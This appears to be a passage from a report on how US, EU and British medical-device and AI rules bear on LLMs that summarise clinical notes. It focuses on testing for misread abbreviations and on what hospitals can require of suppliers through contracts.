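Whether US law requires any of this testing depends first on whether the software is a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some decision-support software from the device definition in 2016. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that it does not analyse medical images or signals. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must also support a health professional's decisions and let that person independently review the basis for its recommendations.

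The last criterion matters for shorthand because a clinician who sees "history of multiple sclerosis" without the original sentence cannot tell that the note said "MS". Showing the original words next to the recommendation makes a misread abbreviation easier to catch, whether or not it settles the software's legal status.

FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking on the law but creates no legally enforceable duties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software. Under a new policy described by Arnold & Porter, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The next day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software that is itself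 a medical device, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

The FDA has also drafted guidance on the whole lifecycle of AI-enabled devices. It marked the draft "not for implementation" and put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance documents.

The FDA is still collecting views on generative AI, which includes LLMs. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the FDA's web page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. Comments were due by 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that hundreds arrived. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI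 in a regulated way.

The FDA discussion paper proposes assessing generative AI-enabled medical devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The developer would first test the device's knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirm that it works in real or realistic conditions. Methods for the second stage range from a test on past patients' data, through a silent trial, to a prospective study. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* adds that the test would cover the finished product as hospitals would use it, not just the underlying LLM.

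Testing the finished product would be better for hospitals than testing the LLM alone, because the software that selects sections and passes them to the LLM can fail even when the LLM doesn't. The second stage could also expose problems with real notes. But the developer would supply the evidence and might collect it at only a few hospitals. A hospital with different templates would still have to check whether any of the test notes resembled its own.

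According to Medical Device Network, the FDA says the tests developers usually run, on past data and fixed benchmarks, give a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real conditions. *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, in National Law Review, also raises the problem of later updates to AI supplied by another company.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary joint guidance in September 2025. The guidance recommends ongoing quality monitoring, which a hospital could do using a labelled sample of its own notes.

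### European and British rules

Workum, van de Sande and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the gap* that an LLM that supports diagnosis or treatment would count as a medical device under the EU's binding Medical Device Regulation. Hospitals could not use such a product until it had passed an assessment that includes clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. That evidence need not include notes from every hospital that later buys the product.

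In January 2025, Workum and colleagues wrote that no laws or guidelines ensured the safe use of LLMs for other uses, such as summarising records or drafting replies to patients, and that the EU's AI Act and data protection law do not require clinical validation. This gap matters because a summary that gets an abbreviation wrong can mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong recommendation.

One proposal is for hospitals to check LLM output themselves, using a checklist that includes "local accuracy", which means that responses should follow the hospital's own policies and preferred ways of communicating. A model could pass that check and still misread the hospital's shorthand, so hospitals that used the checklist would need to add a test on their own notes.

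Philipp and colleagues note that clinical AI may also fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These rules are binding law, but the EU has postponed the duties they impose to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are also binding and cover software with a medical purpose. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes referred NHS organisations to a clinical safety standard called DCB0160, which requires the organisation deploying a system to assess its clinical risks. The hospital therefore shares responsibility with the supplier. The risk assessment is a natural place to record whether the model has been tested on local notes, but a hospital could list "misread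 abbreviation" as a hazard without measuring how often it happens.

When hospitals buy a product, they can ask for more than the law requires. A purchase contract can require the supplier to report test results for each hospital and type of note, with the number of true cases, so a supplier that has only one average from one hospital will have to disclose that. The contract can also require the supplier to allow a silent trial before the first payment.
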